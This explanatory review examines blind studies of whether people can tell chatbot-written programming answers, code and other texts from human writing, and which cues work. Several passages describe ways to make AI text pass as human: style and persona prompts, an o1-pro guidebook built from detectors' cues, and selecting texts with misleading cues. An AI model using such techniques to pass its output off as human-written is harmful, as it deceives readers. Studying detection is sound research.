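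A pair of functions from the same collection shows how little there can be to go on. Both rotate a point around the origin. The programmer calculated the new horizontal position with this line:

`newx = math.cos(radian) * x - math.sin(radian) * y`

ChatGPT wrote:

`rotated_x = x * math.cos(radian) - y * math.sin(radian)`

The mathematics determines nearly everything except the variable name and the order of multiplication. Elsewhere in the function, ChatGPT declared the type of each input and used a ready-made command to convert degrees to radians, where the programmer had written out the formula. These habits might help a reader who saw many examples identify ChatGPT's code, but many programmers share them.

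This test has 880 judgements, many more than the other two, but it covers only 20 functions in each language, and a different selection might have been easier to judge. Before making the selection, the researchers also removed ChatGPT's most conspicuous failures, in which it had produced no code or an empty or incomplete function. These made up about 14% of the Python attempts and 19% of the Java ones.

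Deleting the comments may have removed another clue. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) compared code that was probably AI-generated with matched human code and found a similar structure but more comments in the AI code. Deleting comments makes sense in a study of code alone, but someone who pastes a chatbot's code into a Q&A site may well leave them in.

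Xiaodan Xu and colleagues then trained their detector on the same collection of functions and report that it identified ChatGPT's code effectively. People had scored 50%, so the software could use evidence that they missed, as it did with the answers about short stories in Zhao and colleagues' experiment.

### Why the results disagree

The tests differed in several ways at once:

| | Kabir and colleagues | Bowen Xu and colleagues | Xiaodan Xu and colleagues |
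|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Whole answers | Whole answers | Functions without comments |
| Format | Pairs | Pairs, with a "cannot recognize" option | Single functions |
| Participants | 12 | 7 | 21 for Python, 23 for Java |
| Items | 8 questions | 40 questions | 40 functions |
| Source judged correctly | 80.75% | 86% of questions | 50% and 49.75% |

The format accounts for only part of the gap, since even the lower of the earlier estimates for Kabir's participants on single answers was 67%, well above 50%.

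Much of the remaining gap probably comes from the prose. A whole answer has an opening, an explanation and perhaps a summary, and most of the cues that participants named were features of this prose. Both paired studies also used ChatGPT's default style, and neither team asked for the short, plain reply that a busy programmer might type. Bowen Xu and colleagues even gave the model the standing instruction "You are a software question and answer chatbot for programmers". Xiaodan Xu and colleagues, by contrast, told the model not to explain anything and then deleted the comments, so their participants never saw the chatbot's prose.

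Some people can recognise chatbot code, however. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception?* (Wang, Akins and colleagues, 2023), ten instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 solutions to introductory programming assignments, 14 of them by ChatGPT. They caught 69% of ChatGPT's solutions and wrongly attributed 22% of the students' solutions to it, so they were right about 74% of the time overall. Individual results varied widely, and the more experienced judges did better. The judges knew what the course had covered, so they could suspect a solution that used a method not yet taught, whereas developers looking at functions from unfamiliar GitHub projects had no such standard.

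*Beyond Generating Code* (2023) also reports high accuracy, for teaching fellows judging homework from a data-visualisation course. Its researchers contrasted this with earlier studies in which people failed to recognise AI-written prose, and suggested that the professional setting and the nature of code might explain the difference. The three main studies seem to imply nearly the opposite.

Readers can fail to tell human prose from LLM prose when they see one text at a time. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants were asked whether research abstracts were human-written, LLM-generated or human-written with an LLM's edits. They did no better than chance on any of the three, and judged only about 10% of the abstracts to be entirely LLM-generated.

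Together, these results suggest that readers need something to compare a text with. Readers in a paired test have the other answer, and teachers can draw on years of student work. The developers who judged isolated functions and the people who read single abstracts had neither. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because none of these researchers varied the format, the material and the readers' background separately.

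Mistakes may also have helped participants in the paired studies identify the chatbot's answers. ChatGPT got five of Kabir's eight questions wrong, and some participants said strange errors had given it away. Participants would have fewer such clues if the model made fewer mistakes.

All three teams asked their participants to look for machine-written answers, so that instruction doesn't explain the paired studies' results. It still matters, because people reading ordinary answers don't receive it.

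In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked 28 programmers, mostly students, to find and fix bugs in code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They told half of the group where the code came from. Of the 14 they didn't tell, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised a language model had written it, even though all the participants had just had a tutorial that covered Copilot and could use it during the tasks. This suggests that many programmers don't think about who wrote the code unless someone raises the question. The study didn't measure how accurately programmers can tell AI code from human code, because all the code came from Copilot and the researchers relied on what participants remembered.

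### Newer models and plainer prompts

No published blind test from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked people to tell current chatbots' answers to programming questions from human-written ones. No such test seems to have covered answers that a chatbot wrote after being asked for a plain, forum-like style, either. Recent experiments have addressed related questions. For example, *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (2026) studied how programmers respond when they are told who supposedly wrote a security fix, not whether they can tell who wrote it.

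*Distinguishing Artificial from Authentic* (2026) comes closest to testing style prompts, but it used language models as judges. Researchers generated answers to two beginners' programming exercises using an ordinary prompt, a prompt that gave the model a persona, and a prompt that asked for beginner's mistakes and poor style. A language model then estimated how likely each answer was to be AI-generated.

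The researchers use a statistic called Cliff's δ to report how often these estimates ranked AI answers above real students' answers. It is the chance that a randomly chosen answer from one group scores higher than a randomly chosen answer from the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. If ties count as half, δ converts to an accuracy of (1 + |δ|)/2 on a paired test.

On the first exercise, a judge who always picked the answer with the higher estimate would be right about 74% of the time with the ordinary or persona prompt and about 82% with the deliberate mistakes, so the mistakes seem to have made the chatbot's answers easier to identify. On the second exercise, the mistakes made them harder to identify, and accuracy fell from about 85% to 76%. The persona made little difference on either exercise. Human readers may notice different things, and imitating a beginner differs from imitating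 an experienced programmer who writes tersely. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a prompt for a human style will always work.

There is better evidence that newer models are harder to recognise. In *A comparison of Human, GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 Performance* (Yeadon, Testrow and Peach, 2024), three markers judged 100 submissions from a university physics coding course. Half were entirely students' work, and the rest were partly or entirely AI-generated. The markers saw the 14 plots each submission's code produced, not the code, and rated its authorship from 0 ("Definitely AI") to 3 ("Definitely Human"). GPT-3.5's work averaged 0.03 with minimal changes to the assignment text, and 0.20 when the researchers rewrote the instructions more clearly. GPT-4's work averaged 0.47 with minimal changes and 1.17 with the clearer instructions, while the students' work averaged 2.37.

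The markers still separated the two groups with 85.3% accuracy, but they had 14 plots to judge each time, and the students' plots were better, averaging about 91% against 81% for the best AI group. Markers will lose that clue as the quality gap closes. This, along with the fall in accuracy that Zhao and colleagues found between GPT-4 and GPT-5, suggests that accuracy would probably be below 80% if Kabir's test were repeated with a current model. It is hard to say how far below, because new models' answers may have recognisable features of their own.

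## Blind tests with other kinds of text, and the readers who do well

Fewer than 70 people took the three main blind tests with programming answers and code. Thousands have taken similar tests with other material, from restaurant reviews to radiology reports, and most scored close to chance. A few readers do far better, and ordinary readers' scores vary with what researchers tell them to look for.

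### A review of thirty studies

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Seventeen of the studies, with 2,285 participants in total, cast doubt on whether people could beat chance. Six others, with 916 participants in total, concluded that people could. The remaining seven were inconclusive.

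People did worst with text. Ramos derived 34 estimates of accuracy from the 30 studies, each with a 95% confidence interval. The interval lay entirely above 50% for all three estimates on voices and three of the seven on images, but for only two of the 24 on text. One of those two comes from 576 Hungarian readers, who correctly identified the author of narrative texts 66% of the time. The other comes from a small experiment on conversations.

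"Two of 24" makes readers look worse than they are. Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size for each interval, however many texts each of them judged. With n readers, the interval then lies above 50% only if

accuracy > 0.5 + 0.98/√n

Eight readers would have to average about 85% to count as better than chance by Ramos's method, and two readers could not reach the threshold even with perfect scores. In one of the studies, two people who assess applicants to a physical therapy programme recognised AI-generated personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. A score that rounds to 99% requires at least 67 judgements, so luck can't explain the result, but it does not count as better than chance by Ramos's method.

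Some of the low figures can also mislead. The lowest, 28%, is the chance that language instructors recognised a machine translation. Someone who calls nearly everything human-written will score badly on machine text and well on human text, so this figure alone doesn't show that the instructors did worse than guessing.

The tasks also differ too much for a simple count of studies to mean much, as they include children looking at pictures and surgeons reading research manuscripts. Results vary widely even with one kind of text. Eight spine surgeons could not tell AI-generated personal statements from real ones, and 17 medical-school admissions readers were right 56% of the time, while the two physical therapy assessors made almost no mistakes. Ramos puts the weighted average accuracy at 58% across seven studies of application statements and academic writing.

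The review probably misses relevant studies as well. Ramos searched one database, Scopus, which returned 22,541 records, and stopped screening after the first 1,200 because the last 100 of those contained nothing eligible. The 30 studies include neither *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) nor *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Both papers appeared at large conferences in 2025, and both report readers who beat chance. The review is good evidence that people often fail at this task, but we can't use it to estimate how often they succeed.

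### Advice on mental health and the law

In a newspaper advice column, as on a Q&A site, a stranger asks a question and someone who should know the subject replies in writing. Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, showed 43 Swedish clinicians, nearly all psychologists, questions from such a column, each with the expert's published reply and a reply from GPT-4. The clinicians judged whether an expert or AI had written each reply and were right 45% of the time, which is consistent with guessing.

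The study was small, with six questions, and the researchers ran out of time and money before reaching the sample of more than 95 people they had calculated they needed for yes-or-no judgements. But the clinicians assessed 104 pairs of replies, and 45% of 104 has a 95% confidence interval of about 36% to 55%. Allowing for repeated judgements by the same people would widen the interval, but hardly enough to include the roughly 80% that programmers scored on pairs.

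This result counts against the idea that readers mainly need something to compare a text with, because the clinicians saw both replies. The chatbot's style may explain the difference. In the programming tests, GPT-3.5 answered in its usual style. In this study, the researchers gave GPT-4 twenty earlier columns to draw on, told it to imitate a psychologist writing for the newspaper, and then removed bullet points and other signs of AI writing by hand. Anyone who wants to pass off a chatbot answer as their own can do the same.

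Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?*, used material even closer to a Q&A site. They took 90 questions from Counsel Chat, a public message board where licensed therapists answer, and paired one therapist's reply to each with a reply from ChatGPT, Gemini or Llama. They gave the models no special instructions. Then 150 members of the public and 23 therapists each rated replies to three questions, without knowing that AI might be involved. Afterwards they reread the replies and estimated how likely it was that a language model had written each one.

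Neither group was particularly good at this, not even the licensed therapists, who know how their colleagues write. Readers could have noticed that the models' replies were generally longer and more positive in tone, and that therapists wrote in the first person more often.

Readers did better with legal advice. In a study by Schneiders and colleagues, 110 people living in the UK, not chosen for legal training, told a lawyer's advice from a language model's significantly better than chance. With 110 people, though, even a modest advantage can be statistically significant. In two separate experiments, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyer's, so being able to recognise chatbot advice doesn't necessarily make people wary of it.

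### Five readers who were rarely wrong

Russell and colleagues found much better judges. They hired nine freelancers, all native English speakers, to read articles of under 1,000 words and decide, one article at a time, whether a person or an AI had written each. The human-written articles came from publications such as *The New York Times* and *National Geographic*. A language model wrote a counterpart to each of these, with the same title and subtitle and about the same length.

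All nine judged a first batch of 60 articles, half of them by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers either never used language models or used them only for tasks other than writing. They correctly identified 57% of the AI articles and mislabeled about 52% of the human ones as AI, which is close to guessing, although they rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5. The other five often used language models for writing tasks such as editing and copywriting. They identified 93% of the AI articles and mislabeled 3% of the human ones.

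One of these five people came from the researchers' initial group of five and was nearly perfect. The researchers then looked for four more people with a similar background, and all four did about as well. The first person's success is therefore unlikely to be just individual talent, but five people is still a tiny sample.

The five then judged four more batches of 60 articles, some of which the researchers had disguised. For one batch, the researchers put GPT-4o's articles through an extra round of paraphrasing. For the last, they paid the five readers to list the clues they looked for and compiled the lists into a guidebook. They gave the guidebook to o1-pro, OpenAI's most advanced model at the time, and told it to write articles that a reader following the guidebook would not recognize as AI-written.

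| Source of the AI articles | Majority vote, errors out of 60 | Average reader's accuracy | Weakest reader's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 95% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 | 92% | 75% |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 0 | 95% | 88% |
| o1-pro | 1 | 88% | 58% |
| o1-pro with the guidebook | 0 | 83% | 48% |

The accuracy figures combine each reader's results on human and AI articles. The majority verdict of the five readers was wrong on one of 300 articles. The average reader alone was right about 91% of the time, and someone reading a Q&A site usually has no panel to consult.

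Voting helped so much because the readers made different mistakes. If five people are each wrong 9% of the time, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong on about two articles in 300, close to the one error that occurred. The five readers looked for different things. Only one noticed the names that models often use, although 63% of the GPT-4o articles mentioned an Emily or a Sarah. Another concentrated on whether quotations sounded natural.

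A single reader's method could also stop working without warning. One of the five, who had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, caught only five of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with the guidebook. Another mistook seven of the 30 human-written articles in the last batch for AI-written ones, after making no more than two such mistakes in any earlier batch.

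The five mentioned word choice most often, in 53% of their explanations. Sentence patterns, such as repeated lists of three, came next at 36%, followed by grammar and punctuation, originality, and the style of quotations. The four less successful readers also looked at vocabulary, but they suspected any unusual word, whereas the five knew which words models overuse. The four also expected people to write more correctly than AI, but the reverse was true.

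Even readers this skilled would make many false accusations where chatbot answers are rare. Over all five batches, the five readers caught an average of 87% of the AI articles and mistook 5.6% of the human ones for AI. If a reader did equally well on a site where chatbots wrote 10% of the answers, about 63% of her accusations would be right.

### How rare the skill is, and whether it carries over

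Nobody has measured how many people can do this. Many people use chatbots often, but frequent use doesn't seem to be enough. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had 284 people chat with a program and another person at the same time and then say which was the person. Their accuracy didn't consistently depend on how often they used chatbots or how much they knew about language models.

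Zhao and colleagues tested people on pairs of answers about short stories. People who used chatbots at least a few times a week were better than others at picking out GPT-5's answer, but they had no clear advantage with GPT-4's answers or when asked to pick out the human-written answer instead.

What people use chatbots for may matter more. Russell's five successful readers worked with generated prose and had to notice its faults to fix them. It is unclear whether a programmer who asks a chatbot for code all day develops the same skill. Experience may also matter less when the chatbot's style is obvious. A third of the programmers in Kabir and colleagues' test had never used ChatGPT, yet the group still recognised about four in five of its answers.

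The skill probably would not carry over fully to short technical answers. Russell and colleagues make claims only about non-fiction articles, and several of the clues their readers used need a longer text to appear. An answer with one Linux command and a sentence of explanation has no quotations, invented experts or uplifting conclusion. The words and sentence patterns chatbots often use could still show up in a longer explanation. People on Q&A sites also make more typing errors than appear in the copy-edited articles in this test, which might make unaided human answers easier to recognise.

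The freelancers also worked under favourable conditions. They knew half the articles might be AI-generated, earned $2 per article and wrote a paragraph justifying each verdict. Few people give a Stack Overflow answer that much attention, and Russell and colleagues say that manual review can't keep up with the volume of posts on a forum.

The newest model in these experiments was o1-pro, from late 2024. Average accuracy fell on its ordinary articles, and nearly all of the fall came from the reader who trusted contractions and slang. The other four still averaged about 95%, so the newer model did not make skilled readers less accurate in general. But the readers relied on different signs, and a later model could remove any of those signs.

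Zhao's results show that a cue for spotting AI text can go out of date. GPT-4's answers were longer than people's, and readers rightly treated length as a sign of AI. GPT-5's answers were not reliably longer, but many readers still judged by length. When looking for the AI answer, frequent chatbot users had switched to punctuation and typing errors, which did distinguish GPT-5's answers from people's. This fits the idea that recent exposure keeps a reader's knowledge current, though frequent chatbot users may also differ from other readers in other ways.

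### Warnings, hints and the wording of the task

In the conversation experiment that Ramos includes, Kober, Streit and Wood (2026) had 21 women talk with virtual avatars, some controlled by AI and some by a human experimenter. Accuracy was 85% when participants knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI and 52% when they did not. With only 21 people, the 95% intervals are about 65% to 95% and 32% to 71%, so the warning's true effect could be much smaller or larger than 33 percentage points.

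The effect may also be limited to live conversation. A person who expects an AI can ask probing questions and notice odd replies, while someone who learns of the possibility afterwards has to rely on memory. Readers can go back to a written answer, and the people in the Counsel Chat test did so once they knew that a language model might have written some of the replies, but they still found the task hard.

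A warning could raise a score by making people more suspicious, so that they catch more chatbot text but also accuse more human writers, or by helping them notice real differences. In *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that helps to separate these effects. They showed 50 psychology students 20 dialogues between a doctor and a patient. GPT-4o played the patient in half of them, and a human doctor did in the other half. All the students knew they had to identify the source, but 25 also received a hint describing computer responses as more formal and structured, sometimes longer, less repetitive and free of filler words such as "um".

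| | Without the hint | With the hint |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogues correctly identified | 32% | 52% |
| Human dialogues correctly identified | 78% | 85% |
| Overall accuracy | 55% | 68% |

With the hint, the students' score on human dialogues rose slightly, by an amount that could be chance. It would have fallen if the hint had only made them more suspicious. On the bell-curve model, the separation d between their impressions of the two sources rose from about 0.3 to 1.1. So the hint helped students tell the two apart, at least for these dialogues, though they still mistook nearly half of the AI dialogues for human ones.

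A similar hint would probably help readers of programming answers less. The human dialogues were transcripts of role-played consultations, in which people hesitate and repeat themselves, so the absence of "um" is a useful clue that a chatbot wrote the text. People rarely type "um" when explaining a Linux command, and a careful human answer can be as formal and structured as a chatbot's.

Even the wording of the question affects scores. Zhao and colleagues gave 3,824 people one pair of answers each and asked half of them to find the AI's answer and the other half to find the human's. The two tasks are logically the same, since identifying one answer also identifies the other. By the same conversion as before, people looking for the human's answer were right about 71% of the time with GPT-4 and 55% with GPT-5, compared with 75% and 65% for those looking for the AI's.

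The pairs were the same in both tasks, so the difference must come from how people read them. GPT-5, acting as the judge, scored about 85% on both. People looking for the AI also gave more weight to the features that distinguished the two sources. Perhaps they had a clearer idea of how an AI sounds than of how a person does, which is reasonable given how much people's writing varies. If so, a reader may do better to look for particular signs of a chatbot than to ask whether an answer sounds human.

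### Experience, length and format

The researchers decided who received the hint and who looked for the human answer, so the resulting differences are probably real effects. The evidence that experience helps is weaker, because Russell's freelancers were not assigned to spend years editing AI text. Close readers may be both drawn to editing work and good at spotting AI. If so, giving other people more practice with chatbots would help less than the gap between 57% and 93% suggests.

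Longer texts seem to help mainly those readers who know what to look for. Five of Russell's nine readers did very well with whole articles, but the other four, reading the same articles, only guessed. Clinicians scored 45% on the Swedish advice column, where the experts' replies had a median length of 834 words. In another study in Ramos's review, 20 surgeons read full manuscripts of about 2,500 words and were right about 54% of them. None of these experiments compared short and long versions of the same texts, so the size of the effect of length is unknown.

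A test's format can help readers spot a chatbot, but careful prompting can cancel that advantage. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, participants knew that exactly one of their two partners was a program, could compare the two side by side, and had five minutes to ask whatever they liked. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 only to convince people that it was human, participants picked out the real person 64% of the time. When the researchers also told it to act like an introverted young person who uses slang and knows internet culture, the figure fell to 27%.

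A score of 27% is well below chance, so participants noticed differences between the two partners but drew the wrong conclusion from them, like the freelancer who took slang for a sign of a human writer. Such an instruction takes a few minutes to write, and people who post chatbot answers can reuse it for every question.

Participants did best when they said something strange to see how their partner would react, or tried to override the program's instructions. Readers can't do this with a finished answer. The closest they can come on a Q&A site is to ask the poster for more detail in a comment, and the poster can paste that question into the chatbot too.

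## The cues readers use and how well they work

Readers use cues such as length, tone and layout to judge who wrote an answer. A cue is valid if it is more common in chatbot answers than in human ones, or the reverse, so that seeing it should change a reader's estimate. Programmers in the paired tests named several cues that were valid for GPT-3.5, but in other experiments readers relied on cues that were useless or misleading. Even a valid cue can be too weak to establish who wrote a particular answer.

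### A real cue can be weak

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2024), the final version of their 2023 paper, compared 2,000 pairs of answers to Stack Overflow questions, with one answer in each pair from ChatGPT and one from a person. Software that classifies emotional tone rated 1,707 of the ChatGPT answers and 1,466 of the human answers as positive. A gap that large in so many answers can't plausibly be due to chance, so a positive tone is a valid cue.

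The likelihood ratio measures how strong a cue is. It is the share of chatbot answers with the cue divided by the share of human-written answers with it:

85.35% / 73.30% ≈ 1.16

A reader can multiply the odds that a chatbot wrote the answer by this ratio to update them. If both sources are equally common, the odds start at 1 to 1 and rise to 1.16 to 1, a probability of 54%. If chatbots wrote only 10% of the answers, the probability rises from 10% to about 11%. A reader who attributed every positive answer to ChatGPT and every other answer to a person would be right about 2,241 of the 4,000 answers, or 56%.

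Several weak cues can add up. If an answer had five independent cues of this strength, the probability would rise from 50% to 68%. But cues are rarely independent. A polite answer is often formal too, so a reader who counts politeness and formality separately may be counting the same evidence twice.

### What programmers said they noticed

Kabir and colleagues tested whether twelve programmers could pick out ChatGPT's answer, which they did about four times in five, and then asked them how they had decided. Ten mentioned language style, such as casual or formal wording. Seven mentioned length, and six mentioned writing style, with one citing "good grammar" and another a "header, body, summary format". Five looked for errors that a person would be unlikely to make, and five looked for tricks and insights that come only from experience.

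These are participants' own accounts, and people don't always know what influenced them. The interviewers asked follow-up questions about ChatGPT's style only when a participant had guessed correctly, so the list may reflect successful guesses more than failed ones.

The researchers' analysis of the 2,000 pairs provides a partial check. They used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), a program that counts how often words from different categories appear. Psychologists sorted the words into these categories, which include tentative words such as "perhaps" and internet slang such as "btw". For each category, the researchers subtracted the human average from ChatGPT's and divided the result by the human average.

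| LIWC category | ChatGPT compared with human-written answers |
|---|---|
| Fillers, such as "you know" | −83% |
| Internet slang | −60% |
| Informal language overall | −54% |
| Negative emotion | −34% |
| Tentative words | −10% |
| Clout (confident or influential expression) | +13% |
| Analytical thinking | +21% |

The participants who associated formal language with ChatGPT were right. A participant in Bowen Xu and colleagues' test said ChatGPT's answers were "without any emotion", which was partly right. ChatGPT's answers had fewer words for negative emotions than people's answers, but words for positive emotions were about as common in both.

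The evidence about experience is less direct. Kabir and colleagues found that human answers more often included warnings about side effects and used more words about seeing and hearing, which the researchers took as a sign of personal observation. But LIWC can't detect a clever trick, and it ignores context, so it might classify "kill the process", an ordinary computing instruction, as hostile language.

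A large percentage difference between the human and chatbot averages doesn't necessarily make a cue useful for judging one answer. Suppose that 20% of human answers and 9% of chatbot answers contain internet slang (invented figures, but close to the relative difference for informal language). If both sources are equally common, an answer with slang has a 69% chance of being human-written, while one without slang has only a 53% chance of being a chatbot's. Slang is therefore fairly good evidence of a human writer, but its absence is very weak evidence of a chatbot, because most human answers don't contain slang either.

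### Why length fails as a general rule

Many readers expect a chatbot's answer to be longer than a human's. Kabir and colleagues found that chatbot answers were longer on average, but Bowen Xu and colleagues found that they were shorter. The table gives average lengths in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

| Sample | ChatGPT | Human-written | ChatGPT's answer was longer |
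|---|---|---|---|
| Kabir and colleagues, 517 questions | 266 | 214 | Not reported |
| Bowen Xu and colleagues, 442 Python questions | 236 | 387 | 235 times (53%) |
| Bowen Xu and colleagues, 182 Java questions | 219 | 345 | 89 times (49%) |

ChatGPT's Python answers averaged 172 words and people's averaged 323, yet ChatGPT's answer was longer in slightly more than half of the Python pairs. This can happen because human answers vary widely in length. For example, if ChatGPT answers each of five questions in 172 words and people write 60, 90, 140, 300 and 1,025 words, the human average is 323, but ChatGPT's answer is longer three times out of five.

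Kabir and colleagues' figures show the same unevenness. The standard deviation of answer length, a measure of spread around the average, was 88 tokens for ChatGPT and 246 for people. The human answers averaged 214 tokens, so if their lengths followed a bell curve, about 19% of them would be below zero. People must therefore have written many short answers and a few very long ones.

The two studies disagree about whether humans or ChatGPT write more on average, mostly because of the human answers. The human average differed by 131 to 173 tokens between the studies, while ChatGPT's differed by only 30 to 47, although the two teams may have counted tokens differently. The choice of questions may explain the difference, since people probably write more for popular ones. Bowen Xu and colleagues used only questions with more than five upvotes, whereas about a third of Kabir's questions came from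 the least-viewed 10% on the site.

The prompts also differed. Kabir and colleagues pasted each question into the ChatGPT website, while Bowen Xu's team sent questions directly to the model with a standing instruction about its role. This may explain some of the smaller difference in the length of ChatGPT's answers. Asking a chatbot for only two sentences could change the length far more.

Across all 624 of Bowen Xu's pairs, guessing that the longer answer was ChatGPT's would have been right 52% of the time. Participants did much better, so most of them can't have relied on length alone.

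When readers say an answer is too long, they may mean that it is padded. Kabir and colleagues judged that 77% of ChatGPT's answers contained redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary material, with 87% for how-to questions and 60% for debugging questions. A reader judging whether an answer is padded therefore has to consider what the question needed. One of Bowen Xu's participants said human answers were "usually short and directly point out the solution". That may be true of the typical human answer despite the averages, since a few very long answers raise the average.

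A rule based on unusual lengths might have worked better with GPT-3.5. If its answer lengths followed a bell curve, about 95% of its answers in Kabir's sample had between 90 and 442 tokens. If human lengths followed a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, roughly 40% of human answers fell outside that range. A very short or very long answer would therefore suggest a human author. These figures are estimates from averages and standard deviations, and nobody has tested the rule on readers. It could easily fail with a different model or prompt.

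### Mistakes that readers share

Before ChatGPT's release, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested whether people used the right cues. Across six experiments, 4,600 participants read a total of 7,600 short self-descriptions of the kind people post on Airbnb, a dating site or a freelancing site. People had written some of them, and the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, further trained on real profiles, had generated the rest.

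In the three main experiments, participants identified the source with 50–52% accuracy. Neither a cash bonus for correct answers nor immediate feedback improved accuracy. But participants agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would predict, so they were probably relying on some of the same mistaken cues.

To find those cues, the researchers measured features of each text and analysed how each related to participants' verdicts and to the true source. They also paid 1,300 other people to mark texts that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. The table shows how the odds changed when a feature was present or stronger.

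| Feature | Odds that readers judged the text AI-generated | Odds that it was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive content | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsensical content | +11% | +23% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Rare word pairs | +4% | −33% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Contractions | −5% | +13% |
| First-person pronouns | −8% | No clear link |
| Family words | −9% | No clear link |
| Greater length | −10% | No clear link |

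Readers were right to suspect repetition and nonsense, though they gave repetition too little weight. They misread grammatical problems, unusual wording and contractions, and they trusted personal details that the models could produce just as easily. A rule that used only the marks for nonsense and repetition identified the source 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for readers. That is still a low score, so poor use of cues was only part of the problem. The texts were also only 30 to 90 words long, which gave readers little evidence.

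The researchers then exploited these mistakes by generating many profiles and keeping those that software predicted readers would take for human writing. Participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human-written, compared with 51.7% of the profiles that people had written. The researchers achieved this by choosing the texts with the most misleading cues, without improving the models' writing.

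The low accuracy doesn't carry over directly to programming answers, because Jakesch and colleagues had trained their models to write like the users of each site, while the programmers in the paired tests saw ChatGPT's default style. The direction of a cue can also change between settings. *A moral Turing test* found that people who judged chatbots' moral opinions relied on first-person wording and did better than chance. In the profiles, first-person wording didn't indicate whether a person or a model had written the text.

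Language models can misuse cues too. In an experiment in *Represented but misread* (2026), models judged who had written short chat messages. Most of those that had gone through the later stages of training treated the cues as evidence for the opposite of what they indicated. A chatbot asked who wrote an answer may therefore repeat a reader's mistake rather than correct it.

### An obvious cue that readers missed

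In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 25 people to judge whether a person or AI had written each of 12 text messages. GPT-4 had written half the messages and students the other half, all from the same instructions. Participants were right in 156 of 300 judgments, or 52%, which is no better than guessing.

Emojis appeared in 66% of GPT-4's messages and 2% of the students'. A reader who assigned every message with an emoji to GPT-4 and the rest to students would have been right 82% of the time. Only five of the 25 participants mentioned emojis when explaining their verdicts, and three of those five thought emojis suggested a human writer because they weren't sure AI could use them. Twelve participants expressed uncertainty about their decisions, and one described relying on "a gut feeling".

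The researchers also trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort texts into groups, and tested it on messages written for people whose messages were not in the training data. It averaged 92% accuracy across the two sources with links removed, and still averaged 88.7% when the researchers also standardised emojis, punctuation, capital letters and message length. The wording itself must therefore have differed in ways that participants missed or misread.

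The classifier was trained on labelled messages from the same model and group of students it was tested on, so it would not necessarily work elsewhere. The participants had no such training and relied on what they already believed about AI. A fairer comparison would give people the same examples first.

### Writers who expect a detector

Cues also depend on what writers think will happen to their text. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. He told 12 that a detector would scan their work and didn't mention this to the other nine. Then 251 judges compared pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". Tabach didn't tell the judges that both writers had access to the same chatbot.

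The judges chose the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons. Both groups of writers had copied heavily from the chatbot, and their texts overlapped on every feature Tabach measured, including sentence length, vocabulary variety, contractions and first-person words. He concludes that the judges noticed something these measurements did not capture.

One writer in the warned group may account for much of the result. This person never used the chatbot and wrote two pieces, which judges chose 76% and 72% of the time. Without those two pieces, judges chose the warned writers' work in 52.1% of 1,821 comparisons. If every judgement were independent, a result at least that far from 50% would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The true figure is probably higher, because the same 41 pieces were judged repeatedly and the judgements were therefore not independent.

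This writer's pieces had frequent contractions, personal phrasing and sentences of varying length, all of which are fairly easy to measure. Comparing the averages of two small groups could easily hide one writer who differed from everyone else. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a quality that only people can sense. It does suggest that a warning can change how people work, since warned writers spent longer on each piece and several stopped using the chatbot, which no unwarned writer did.

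### Why cues stop working

A cue can become less reliable if chatbots stop producing it or people start. Suppose 40% of chatbot answers and 5% of human answers end with an offer of further help. The likelihood ratio is 8, so if both sources are equally common, an answer with this ending has an 89% chance of being from a chatbot. Now suppose a new model makes the offer in only 10% of answers, and people who tidy their drafts with a chatbot raise the human share to 8%. The ratio falls to 1.25 and the chance to 56%. Readers who learned the cue earlier will probably still be just as confident in it.

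Some cues, such as strange errors, disappear as models improve. Others disappear because people learn about them. For example, a poster can quickly delete a closing offer of help, or tell the chatbot not to write one. Once a cue is well known, it may help readers catch mainly careless posters.

Readers can also learn a cue from one model and apply it to another that behaves differently. The models in Jakesch's experiments used contractions more than people did, whereas later chatbots have often used formal wording. In the earlier experiment with answers about short stories, many readers still treated length as a sign of AI with GPT-5, when it was no longer reliable.

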